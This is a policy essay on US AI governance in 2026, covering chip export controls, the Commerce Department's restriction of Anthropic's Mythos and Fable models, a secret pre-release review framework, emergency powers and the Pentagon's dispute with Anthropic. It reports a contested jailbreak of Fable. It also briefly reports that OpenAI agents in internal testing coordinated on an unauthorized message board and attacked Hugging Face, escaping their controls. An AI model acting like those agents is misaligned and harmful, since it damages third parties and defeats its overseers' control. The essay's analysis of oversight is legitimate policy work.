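Amodei has argued since January 2025 that chip controls are the most important way to keep democracies ahead. He expected that training AI smarter than almost all people would take millions of chips, which American companies could buy but China could buy only if the controls failed. He thought it would be dangerous for both countries to have such AI, partly because China might direct more of its talent and money to military uses. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

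Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years, while Chinese companies had gained a motive to build their own chips and customers to buy them. He wants the world's AI developers, about half of whom he believes are Chinese, to keep writing software for American hardware. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar case. He proposed judging the race by market share, so that the United States would have won if most of the world used American chips and models.

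For decades Congress has asked officials to consider whether foreign buyers can get a product of comparable quality, in sufficient quantity, elsewhere, since withholding it would then only hurt American companies. Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's best and in short supply, so Huang's argument does not yet meet this test. The argument would be much stronger if Chinese production caught up.

Huang and Sacks also assume that China would keep relying on American chips if it could buy them. Sacks undermined this assumption in December 2025, when he said China was turning down the H200 because it wanted to make its own chips. If Beijing wants independence either way, sales give Chinese labs more compute now without preserving much American influence. Their argument is stronger outside China, because a country that can't buy from Nvidia may well turn to Huawei once Huawei has chips to spare.

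### Partners who are not democracies

In the Persian Gulf, the Trump administration has acted on the argument for selling widely. In May 2025 the president announced AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), including a planned 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE's national security adviser chairs G42, the Emirati company building the campus. That November the Commerce Department approved selling G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each.

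OpenAI is a partner in the Abu Dhabi campus and presents it as part of a program to spread "democratic AI". The company uses the phrase to mean, among other things, that people can choose how they use AI and that governments do not use it to amass control. The UAE has no elected national government and has kept the human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor in prison since 2017. American companies can set conditions on how customers use their models, but Emirati citizens would still lack a court or a newspaper that could expose a violation. In the UAE, "democratic AI" can mean only that a company from a democracy made the system.

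Sacks replied that the alternative was Chinese AI in the Gulf, and that smuggling would be easy to detect because server racks weigh about two tons each and inspectors can count them. American companies would also run many of the chips themselves. These are reasonable arguments for the deals as a way to compete with China. They do not support the moral version of the lead argument, in which a democracy's lead protects freedom everywhere, because the deals strengthen two governments that deny their citizens political freedom.

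Anthropic has also compromised. Amodei counts autocracies with large data centers among the dangers of powerful AI, and he opposed building such centers in the Gulf. But in July 2025 he told employees that the company would seek investment from the region, even though this would probably enrich dictators, because it had become too hard to stay at the frontier without the money. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic that September.

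The Gulf deals depend on continued American permission. The November 2026 rule restored the license requirement for a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and the UAE. A later administration could therefore set conditions on surveillance or stop new sales, but it could do little about chips already there.

### Researchers under suspicion

Export controls identify foreigners by nationality, and a government worried about leaks may start to treat nationality as evidence. The Justice Department began its China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Some of its targets were spies, such as Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who received a 20-year sentence for trying to steal jet engine technology. But prosecutors also charged academics with failing to disclose Chinese jobs or funding, often without alleging that they had passed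 on any secrets.

In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases under the Justice Department's China Initiative, with 148 defendants, nearly 90 percent of them of Chinese heritage. Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants, though many of the others were abroad, where the courts could not reach them. The government dropped its case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, a year after arresting him. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, a University of Tennessee researcher, after a jury failed to agree. The department ended the program in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official who reviewed it, had found no evidence of racial bias in its prosecutions, but said it had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard for prosecuting people with ties to China.

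The sociologist Yu Xie and his colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22. They found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Scientists who felt strongly about the subject may have been more likely to answer. But publication records, which show where scientists work, also show that departures of experienced scientists of Chinese descent rose by 75 percent after the China Initiative began. About two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and better-funded Chinese universities must account for some of the rise, but the records don't show how much each cause contributed.

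The Carnegie Endowment traced 100 top Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Pay and compute at American labs probably explain much of why they stayed. A rule that made it harder for foreign staff to see model weights would make those labs less attractive.

Prosecutors can also pursue theft without a program aimed at one country. They charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, two years after the initiative ended, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing the company's AI secrets to benefit China.

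## Who decides which AI models may be released?

Export controls on AI used to deal almost entirely with chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied them to two American models, and within weeks federal officials were deciding when leading labs could release their models and to whom. Congress has not expressly given officials that power, and they have not published the rules they follow.

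### From Mythos to the June order

Anthropic itself made the first decision to hold back its Mythos model. When it announced Mythos in April 2026, it did not offer the model to the public because it was so good at finding software flaws. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected companies and agencies access so that they could repair their systems.

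The government could already test such models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center had evaluated models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release since 2024, and many of the other leading labs joined in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. But labs take part voluntarily, and the center cannot stop a release.

White House officials wanted something firmer. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), their May draft of an executive order gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14. Trump dropped the 90-day plan after industry leaders argued that it would slow American AI relative to China, according to the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank.

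On June 2 he signed a milder version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409. Its procedure has three steps:

1. Officials develop a classified test of a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model is powerful enough to be a "covered frontier model".
2. The lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to anyone else.
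3. The lab and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

The order does not limit how long the trusted partners have exclusive access to the model, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. The test covers only hacking, so a model that could help build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Labs take part voluntarily, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

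### Eighteen days in June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a model with stronger safeguards released to the public three days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from a nonprofit's lawsuit over the government's new rules, says Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply.

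American users therefore lost access because of a rule about foreigners. The rule would have been easy to evade if Anthropic had managed to enforce it more narrowly. The R Street Institute points out that the letter did not stop an American from asking the model a question and sending the answer abroad.

Allies lost access too. Anthropic had offered Mythos to the European Union in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and had to withdraw it days later. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, who found the move "baffling" when the government was also loosening controls on chip sales to China. A week before the letter, Trump had signed a memorandum intended to ensure that no company could cut the American military off from AI it depends on, yet the government then made Anthropic cut off allies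 who were using Mythos to find flaws in their critical systems.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for those partners (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was back on sale the next day.

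OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on the same day as the partial release of Mythos. At the government's request, it offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress thinks the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other lab. He has no direct evidence that officials threatened OpenAI, but they hardly needed to, because OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose two products in an evening. Officials were also restricting GPT-5.6 before the framework for these reviews was finished.

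### What did the tester find?

The government acted because a tester had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks, giving the government's side, said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could give someone a working cyberweapon. Officials asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and it refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon, based on press reports.

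Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and consisted essentially of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any jailbreak. Anthropic, the American and British governments and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and its statement did not mention any earlier request to withdraw the model.

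The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. Looking for a flaw to repair starts the same way as looking for one to exploit, so a request that looks routine to a defender can alarm an intelligence official. The accounts differ on whether Fable went on to produce a working attack and whether it did anything GPT-5.5 could not.

Both sides also had interests. Anthropic wanted its product back. Amazon's warning is harder to dismiss because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it had little to gain from a false alarm. But a security researcher who reviewed the findings told reporters that the testers had asked what "normal defenders would ask AI", and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Defense Secretary Hegseth, whose department had already blacklisted Anthropic, celebrated the letter as proof that he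 had been right to throw the company out. His reaction made the technical explanation harder to trust, although it does not show why Commerce acted.

Without the evidence, outsiders also cannot tell why Commerce lifted the controls. The company may have dealt with a serious danger, or the danger may never have been serious.

### Is a prompt an export?

Commerce sent the letter as a confidential "is informed" notice, which it can use to require a license for an export. But it is far from clear that a foreigner who types a question into Fable receives an export.

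Rozenshtein distinguishes between the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model. Weights are the easiest to control, because anyone who has them can copy the technology. But the weights of Fable and Mythos stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights would affect only the company's foreign employees, possibly including some of the people needed to fix the flaw.

The government would have a stronger case for restricting a model's answers. Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items, which can include tools for cyberattacks, so they might cover an answer that helped someone build such a tool. Blocking the rest of the model's output would then make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which was in dispute. But Commerce restricted the models themselves. Its letter did not rely on the theory about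 answers, according to Harvard Law Review, which analyzed the text after Bloomberg published it.

The deemed-export rule covers foreigners in the United States only if someone "releases" controlled technology to them. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Fable users see the model's answers but not its weights or source code.

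Commerce could reply that access lets a rival copy a model by distillation, as Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese labs do. But the rules on ordinary software weaken this reply. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet giving a foreigner that version inside the United States does not count as a deemed export.

The department's choice of legal provisions was odd. One provision it cited concerns military intelligence users in specific countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. Anthropic may also have a defense under an exception for widely distributed software, according to Harvard Law Review.

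In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes this as evidence that existing law does not clearly cover such use. The evidence is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already has.

Anthropic obeyed the letter within hours. Legion Legaltech sued over it on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before the courts had much time to consider whether the letter was legal. Even a legally weak order can therefore keep a model off the market for weeks, which may be all that officials want.

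### The unpublished framework

On August 3 an unnamed White House official told Axios that the framework was finished but would not describe it. The official admitted it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies went to the White House and agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview of the framework. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models, whose developers might then have to follow rules that only their larger competitors had read.

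Protect Democracy, whose stated mission is to prevent the United States from becoming more authoritarian, asked four agencies for the records on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act. The act lets anyone request federal records but exempts some kinds. The group sued on September 1, and within two weeks the government released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost nothing readable in them except the names of two officials who had taken part.

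Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the list of trusted partners, the legal authority for the system, and the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a software-flaw clearinghouse that the White House launched in July. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, said it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would withhold them all.

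The office had to supply an index describing what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the index item by item:

| Records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
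| Draft executive order, offered as the record on legal authority | 7 | May 24 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to labs naming the trusted partners for a covered model | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

The earliest message is from June 25, the day before Lutnick's partial release and the limited launch of GPT-5.6. The government was therefore clearing individual customers five weeks before it finished the framework.

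The only record the office offered on legal authority is a draft from nine days before Trump signed the order. The signed order cites no specific statute for the framework, and Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully impose mandatory licensing without one. A truly voluntary program needs much less authority, which may be why the administration insists on calling the program voluntary.

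The national security claim is also hard to reconcile with what the White House official said in August, because that exemption applies only to classified information. Officials may have classified the framework later, or parts of it may repeat the classified threshold. A judge can read the seven pages in private and decide whether the claim is valid. But Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by November 6, and labs were releasing new models in the meantime.

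GOLD EAGLE depends on the 2015 cybersecurity law, which protects companies from liability when they share information about threats. Those protections were due to expire on September 30, and an administration official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without them. Protect Democracy complained that Congress, too, had not seen the program's terms, yet had to consider renewing the protections for it.

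### Who does the testing?

The Commerce Department's testing center could have given the system a more independent basis. It publishes some of its findings. In July, for example, it and Britain's testing institute published findings on the Chinese model Kimi K3. But under Trump's order, the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency that works largely in secret, decides which models to cover. The order does not mention the center, and it gives only a consulting role to the agency that oversees the center, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

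By November the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that month that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)).

The center was never fully independent, since it belongs to a department whose head serves the president, and there is no evidence that the White House has changed a test result. But a formal chain of command at least shows who is responsible for a finding. With informal reporting, it would be hard to find out whether a political adviser had asked for a different finding. A lab that failed a sound test could also blame politics.

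### The danger and the delay

The administration has a good case for reviewing models before release. Anthropic had thought Mythos too dangerous for a general launch. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board, and some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to the outside investigation that Protect Democracy describes in its complaint. If a new model can find thousands of flaws, a month's head start could allow banks and hospitals to repair many of them before criminals get the model. Switching off a model that a lab hosts doesn't undo the break-ins it has already made possible.

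The executive branch built a system in two months, whereas legislation might have taken years. The system's first interventions were short. GPT-5.6 launched publicly 12 days after its preview, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Fable after 18 days.

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. With longer delays, labs would certainly lose revenue and customers abroad. But a lab waiting for permission to release a model can usually keep using it for research, so a 30-day review need not shorten the American lead by 30 days. The review also delays Chinese labs' efforts to copy the model by distillation. The Fable letter was more harmful to the American lead because it locked out Anthropic's own foreign researchers.

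A more basic limitation of reviewing releases is that the review comes too late to prevent accidents during internal testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested inside OpenAI. A government worried about such accidents would need to know what happens inside the labs.

Speed and danger also do little to justify the secrecy. The administration's defenders cite national security and say the document is still changing. Publishing the test questions could spoil the test, and a list of trusted partners might show hackers where to find the most capable models or reveal the labs' customers to competitors. These are good reasons to withhold the questions and perhaps the list.

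Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepts that officials may need to classify the benchmark but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". More than two dozen groups from the left and right made a similar demand in a letter that Semafor reported. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack supports their argument. Within about six weeks, the company published a 37-page report on how its safeguards had failed, and outside evaluators published their own analysis. If a company can disclose that much about an AI system that escaped its controls, the government can probably disclose who reviews a model, for how long, and what happens when officials object.

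### Room for favoritism

A lab that has seen the framework may know what the government expects, but other labs can only guess. The June order also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. A company might still sue over a particular act by officials, but it would first have to find out about it. As Protect Democracy writes, "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify."

Conner gives two examples of how a president could abuse control over model releases. Officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. Or a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Even an honest official's decision could be worth billions of dollars to a lab that is about to sell shares. The James Madison Institute, which has little in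 common with Conner politically, also expects any point of control over releases to become a political tool.

These abuses are hypothetical, and there is no proof that favoritism decided any release in 2026. The administration also restricted OpenAI, which had agreed to supply the Pentagon while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon, so hostility to Anthropic can't explain the whole system. But Commerce used a compulsory order on Anthropic, which the administration was already fighting, while OpenAI got a request. There may have been a technical reason for the difference, and a published standard would let an official who had acted fairly prove it.

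The system is also getting harder for outsiders to understand. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

### What a lawful version would need

The lightest proposal came in May, before the June order, when Ball and fellow analyst Kevin Frazier suggested that labs voluntarily give the federal testing center their most capable new models a few weeks before release. That would need no new law or legal theory, but the government would have no way to stop a lab that refused, or that took part and ignored the results.

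Amodei published a stronger plan on June 10, two days before the Commerce letter. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they can carry passengers. Any model trained with more than a set amount of compute would need testing by a qualified third party, either a public agency or a private firm that the government authorizes and inspects. The tests would cover the four dangers he lists, including hacking and biological weapons, and the government could block or reverse a release based on the results. Labs would also have to protect their weights and promptly report serious incidents.

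If this had been law on June 12, an outside tester would have examined the jailbreak, and Commerce would have had to explain why the findings made Fable unacceptable. But Amodei asks for protection against favoritism without saying how it would work, and Dave Karpf's question about who pays the evaluators would apply to private testers.

Conner focuses on the lack of a procedure. He would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but he wants to require disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override, regardless of which legal authority officials use. The requirements need to be this broad because an administration could otherwise ignore the new law and send another export letter. He describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues.

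The Remote Access Security Act alone would do much less. It could settle whether the Commerce Department may restrict foreigners' access to a model, but it would put those decisions under export law, which already exempts the department from most of the usual duties to take public comments and defend its rules in court. The government would have firmer authority to send a letter like the one Anthropic received, but companies would still have no standard to meet.

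Congress could borrow a procedure from free speech law, although courts have not settled how far that law protects AI models. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that if a state board wanted to ban a film, it had to act quickly, go to court itself and prove its case. For AI, Congress could let officials halt a release at once but require them to give the company written reasons and persuade a judge within, say, two weeks. The judge could examine classified evidence in private, and the government could publish a summary. Under this procedure, Commerce could have acted just as quickly on June 12, but it would soon have had to show a judge that the jailbreak did what Sacks said it did.

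## Are emergency powers given back?

The deadline in *Freedman v. Maryland* works because officials who act first must soon justify their actions to a judge. Most emergency powers in American law have no such deadline. Defenders of extraordinary measures in the AI race usually say the measures will be temporary, and the Cold War provides a long record of whether such promises are kept. Within three years, Congress took back some of the powers it had granted for the Korean War. Others lasted for decades, and one was used in February 2026 to threaten Anthropic.

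### The garrison state

In "The Garrison State" (January 1941), the American political scientist Harold Lasswell gave the classic account of how a long military rivalry could change a democracy by putting specialists in violence in charge. Air raids had made civilians as vulnerable as soldiers, so he thought governments might organize all of society for war. The new rulers would understand management and propaganda as well as fighting. They would keep the language of democracy, but legislatures and elections would no longer decide anything. They would use war scares to persuade people to accept a lower standard of living.

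Lasswell offered this as a possibility to guard against. It fits a permanent contest better than a short race. If one country soon gained a decisive advantage, its government could no longer point to a rival to justify exceptional powers. In the continuing contest that Anthropic expects, governments would always have a rival to point to.

Aaron Friedberg, a political scientist at Princeton, later asked why the United States had not become a garrison state. His book *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) argues that officials in the early Cold War wanted much more central control than they got. Congress refused to make military training compulsory for all young men. Plans to move factories away from likely bomb targets had little result. The government bought most of its weapons from private companies instead of building them in its own arsenals. Military spending fell from about 14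 percent of the economy in 1953 to less than 5 percent in the late 1970s.

Friedberg thinks American resistance to central control helped the country win the Cold War by leaving more money and talent to the private economy and keeping the burden light enough for voters to accept for forty years. The Soviet Union came much closer to Lasswell's garrison state and exhausted itself. A comparison of two such different countries can't prove this, and the American government was also an enormous customer and paid for about two-thirds of the country's research and development in the mid-1960s. But the outcome counts against the idea that a democracy must copy its rival's central control to keep up.

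Friedberg mainly measures how much money, labor and industry the state controlled. A government can control little of these and still accumulate legal powers it rarely uses, so his book is less reassuring about emergency law.

### Rossiter's conditions

Clinton Rossiter, another American political scientist, thought democracies sometimes needed such powers. His *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) compares emergency government in ancient Rome, Germany, France, Britain and the United States. He considered no sacrifice too great for democracy, "least of all the temporary sacrifice of democracy itself". His warning came from Germany, where Article 48 of the 1919 constitution let the president rule by decree. Presidents used it more than 250 times before Hitler turned it against the republic.

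Rossiter set eleven conditions for a legitimate emergency government. Eight of them are easy to apply to a single measure:

1. The measure is necessary to preserve the state and its constitution.
2. The people who will use the power do not decide when it begins.
3. The government provides for its end at the start.
4. The measure has a basis in law.
5. It goes no further than the crisis requires.
6. Its effects are not permanent.
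7. Officials remain answerable for everything they do under it.
8. The people who use the power do not decide when it ends.

The list is weak because nobody enforces it. A government that has taken emergency powers can usually decide for itself whether it is meeting the conditions, unless a court or legislature is strong enough to disagree.

### An emergency that outlasted its war

On December 16, 1950, after Chinese troops had driven back American and allied forces in Korea, President Truman declared a national emergency. The fighting stopped in July 1953, but no president ended the emergency. The government relied on it for purposes unrelated to Korea, in 1963 for its trade embargo on Cuba and in 1968, under President Lyndon Johnson, to limit American companies' investments abroad.

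In 1973 a special Senate committee, led by the Democrat Frank Church and the Republican Charles Mathias, reported that four national emergencies were still in force. The oldest dated from the banking crisis of 1933. The others were Truman's and two that President Richard Nixon declared, over a postal strike in 1970 and the country's international payments in 1971. The committee counted 470 provisions of federal law that gave the president extra powers in an emergency, including powers to seize property, control transport and communications, and restrict travel. It pointed out that most Americans had lived their whole lives under emergency rule.

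Most of these powers were unused, and Americans in 1973 could still vote, publish and sue. The country had not become Lasswell's garrison state. But a future president could have used the powers without asking Congress, and the public had largely forgotten them.

Congress has ended only some of the emergency powers in the Defense Production Act, which it passed in September 1950 so that the government could direct industry for the Korean War. In 1953 it let the sections on wages, prices and the seizure of property lapse, but it kept the president's power to put government orders ahead of other customers' and has renewed the law dozens of times since. It has also widened the meaning of "national defense" to include energy, disaster response and the protection of critical infrastructure. In 2020 the Trump administration used the law to get ventilators for Covid-19 patients. In 2023 President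 Biden used it to make AI companies report on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models, a requirement that ended when Trump revoked Biden's order.

Expiry dates help explain why Congress took back some of these powers and not others. Wage and price controls annoyed nearly everyone, so few members wanted to vote to renew them once the fighting stopped. Priority orders affect few voters directly, and Congress has found them easy to renew. Expiry dates therefore protect better against powers that most people notice than against powers over a handful of AI labs.

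### What the Court and Congress took back

Truman also tested how much he could do without Congress. In April 1952 he ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, which he said would endanger the troops in Korea. His order cited the emergency of 1950. A 1947 law let him ask a court to delay the strike for 80 days, but he chose not to use it.

On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that neither a statute nor the Constitution allowed the seizure. Truman gave the mills back, and the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days. In a separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that emergency powers are consistent with free government "only when their control is lodged elsewhere than in the Executive who exercises them". His condition is nearly the same as Rossiter's rule about who should begin and end an emergency.

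*Youngstown* shows that a court can stop a president during a war. It offers much less protection when Congress has passed a broad law, and presidents have found many such laws to use.

The Senate committee's work led to the National Emergencies Act of 1976. In September 1978, the act ended the powers that rested on the four old emergencies. Under the act, a president must name the laws he is using, and a new emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. The act also let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both houses. But in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in another case that such votes are binding only if Congress presents them to the president, who can veto them. Congress changed the act in 1985 to fit the ruling, so it now needs a two-thirds majority in each house to end an emergency that the president wants to keep.

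Under the act, presidents must publicly renew emergencies every year, but few emergencies have ended because of it. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. It did end the Covid-19 emergency in 2023, with President Biden's signature. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 has lasted longer than the one that led to the reform, and more than 40 emergencies were in force by 2025.

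### Power for data centers

On his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, Trump declared a national energy emergency and told agencies to use any emergency authority they had to speed up energy projects. The next day, at the announcement of OpenAI's Stargate data center project, he said emergency declarations would help its builders get the electricity they needed. In an April order on the power grid, he cited the emergency and named AI data centers as a cause of rising demand.

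The Interior Department used the declaration to shorten environmental reviews on public land. It said reviews that normally took a year would take about 14 days, and the most thorough reviews would take 28 days instead of about two years. In May 2025 the Energy Department ordered a Michigan coal plant, J.H. Campbell, to stay open just before it was due to retire. The order lasted 90 days, and the department renewed it in August and November. The department issued the order under an older law that lets the energy secretary act without a presidential declaration, so ending the national emergency would not by itself have closed the plant.

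Data centers' demand for electricity was growing quickly, and China had been adding electricity capacity much faster than the United States. But the declaration's definition of energy left out wind and solar power, even though solar panels and batteries made up most of the capacity that American companies planned to add that year. A government mainly worried about a shortage of electricity for AI would have had little reason to exclude them. In February 2025 the Senate rejected a resolution to end the emergency by 52 votes to 47.

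People who live near the projects have less time to object to them, and Midwestern electricity customers pay to keep the coal plant running. These harms are modest compared with censorship or surveillance, but they show how the AI race can turn a long-term supply problem, which Congress had time to address, into an emergency that the president declares alone.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over a contract. Defense and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for them, allowing work such as offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, these limits were only written terms, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude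 or block any use of it. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That fall the Pentagon asked for a new clause letting it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. His objection to surveillance was closer to his general rule on how democracies may use AI.

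Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, it faced blacklisting or an order under the Defense Production Act. The threat to use the act is well established, since the court relied on an account by Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, who was in the room, and the government did not dispute her account.

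It is unclear whether the Defense Production Act could have forced Anthropic to drop its limits. The act's regulations normally let a supplier reject a priority order from a customer who won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regular terms. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the act, so no court had to decide.

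Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred everyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The only written analysis of the risk, a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, is dated March 2, and Hegseth did not sign the designation until March 3. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

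### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth's designation used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that Congress gave the appeals court in Washington exclusive jurisdiction over the second law. By late 2026 the courts had treated the government's measures differently:

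| Measure | Law behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies | None named in his announcement | Judge Rita Lin blocked it in March and ruled against it in August |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | None, as the government conceded | Lin blocked it in March and struck it down in August |
| First supply chain designation | Section 3252, from a 2010 defense act | Lin blocked it in March and struck it down in August |
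| Second supply chain designation | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | The D.C. Circuit refused to pause it in April and upheld it in September |

Lin issued her injunction on March 26, but three D.C. Circuit judges refused a similar request on April 8. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

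In her final judgment of August 27, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and broken the 2010 law. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that she also refused to delay her ruling by seven days, because the government had already worked under the injunction for five months without showing serious harm.

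A week later Commerce Secretary Lutnick said Anthropic had resolved its problems with the administration. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Says Its Anthropic Ban Is On, Despite Lutnick Remarks* (2026) reports that Michael contradicted him the same day, saying the company was still a designated supply chain risk. Lin's ruling did not touch the designation under the 2018 law, so Michael was not necessarily defying her. But his statement, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026), did not mention that distinction, and a contractor could easily have concluded that nothing had changed.

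On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The 2010 law defines the risk as sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the 2018 law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a system. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A company that trains its own limits into a model could therefore count as a risk even if its intentions are good. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law.

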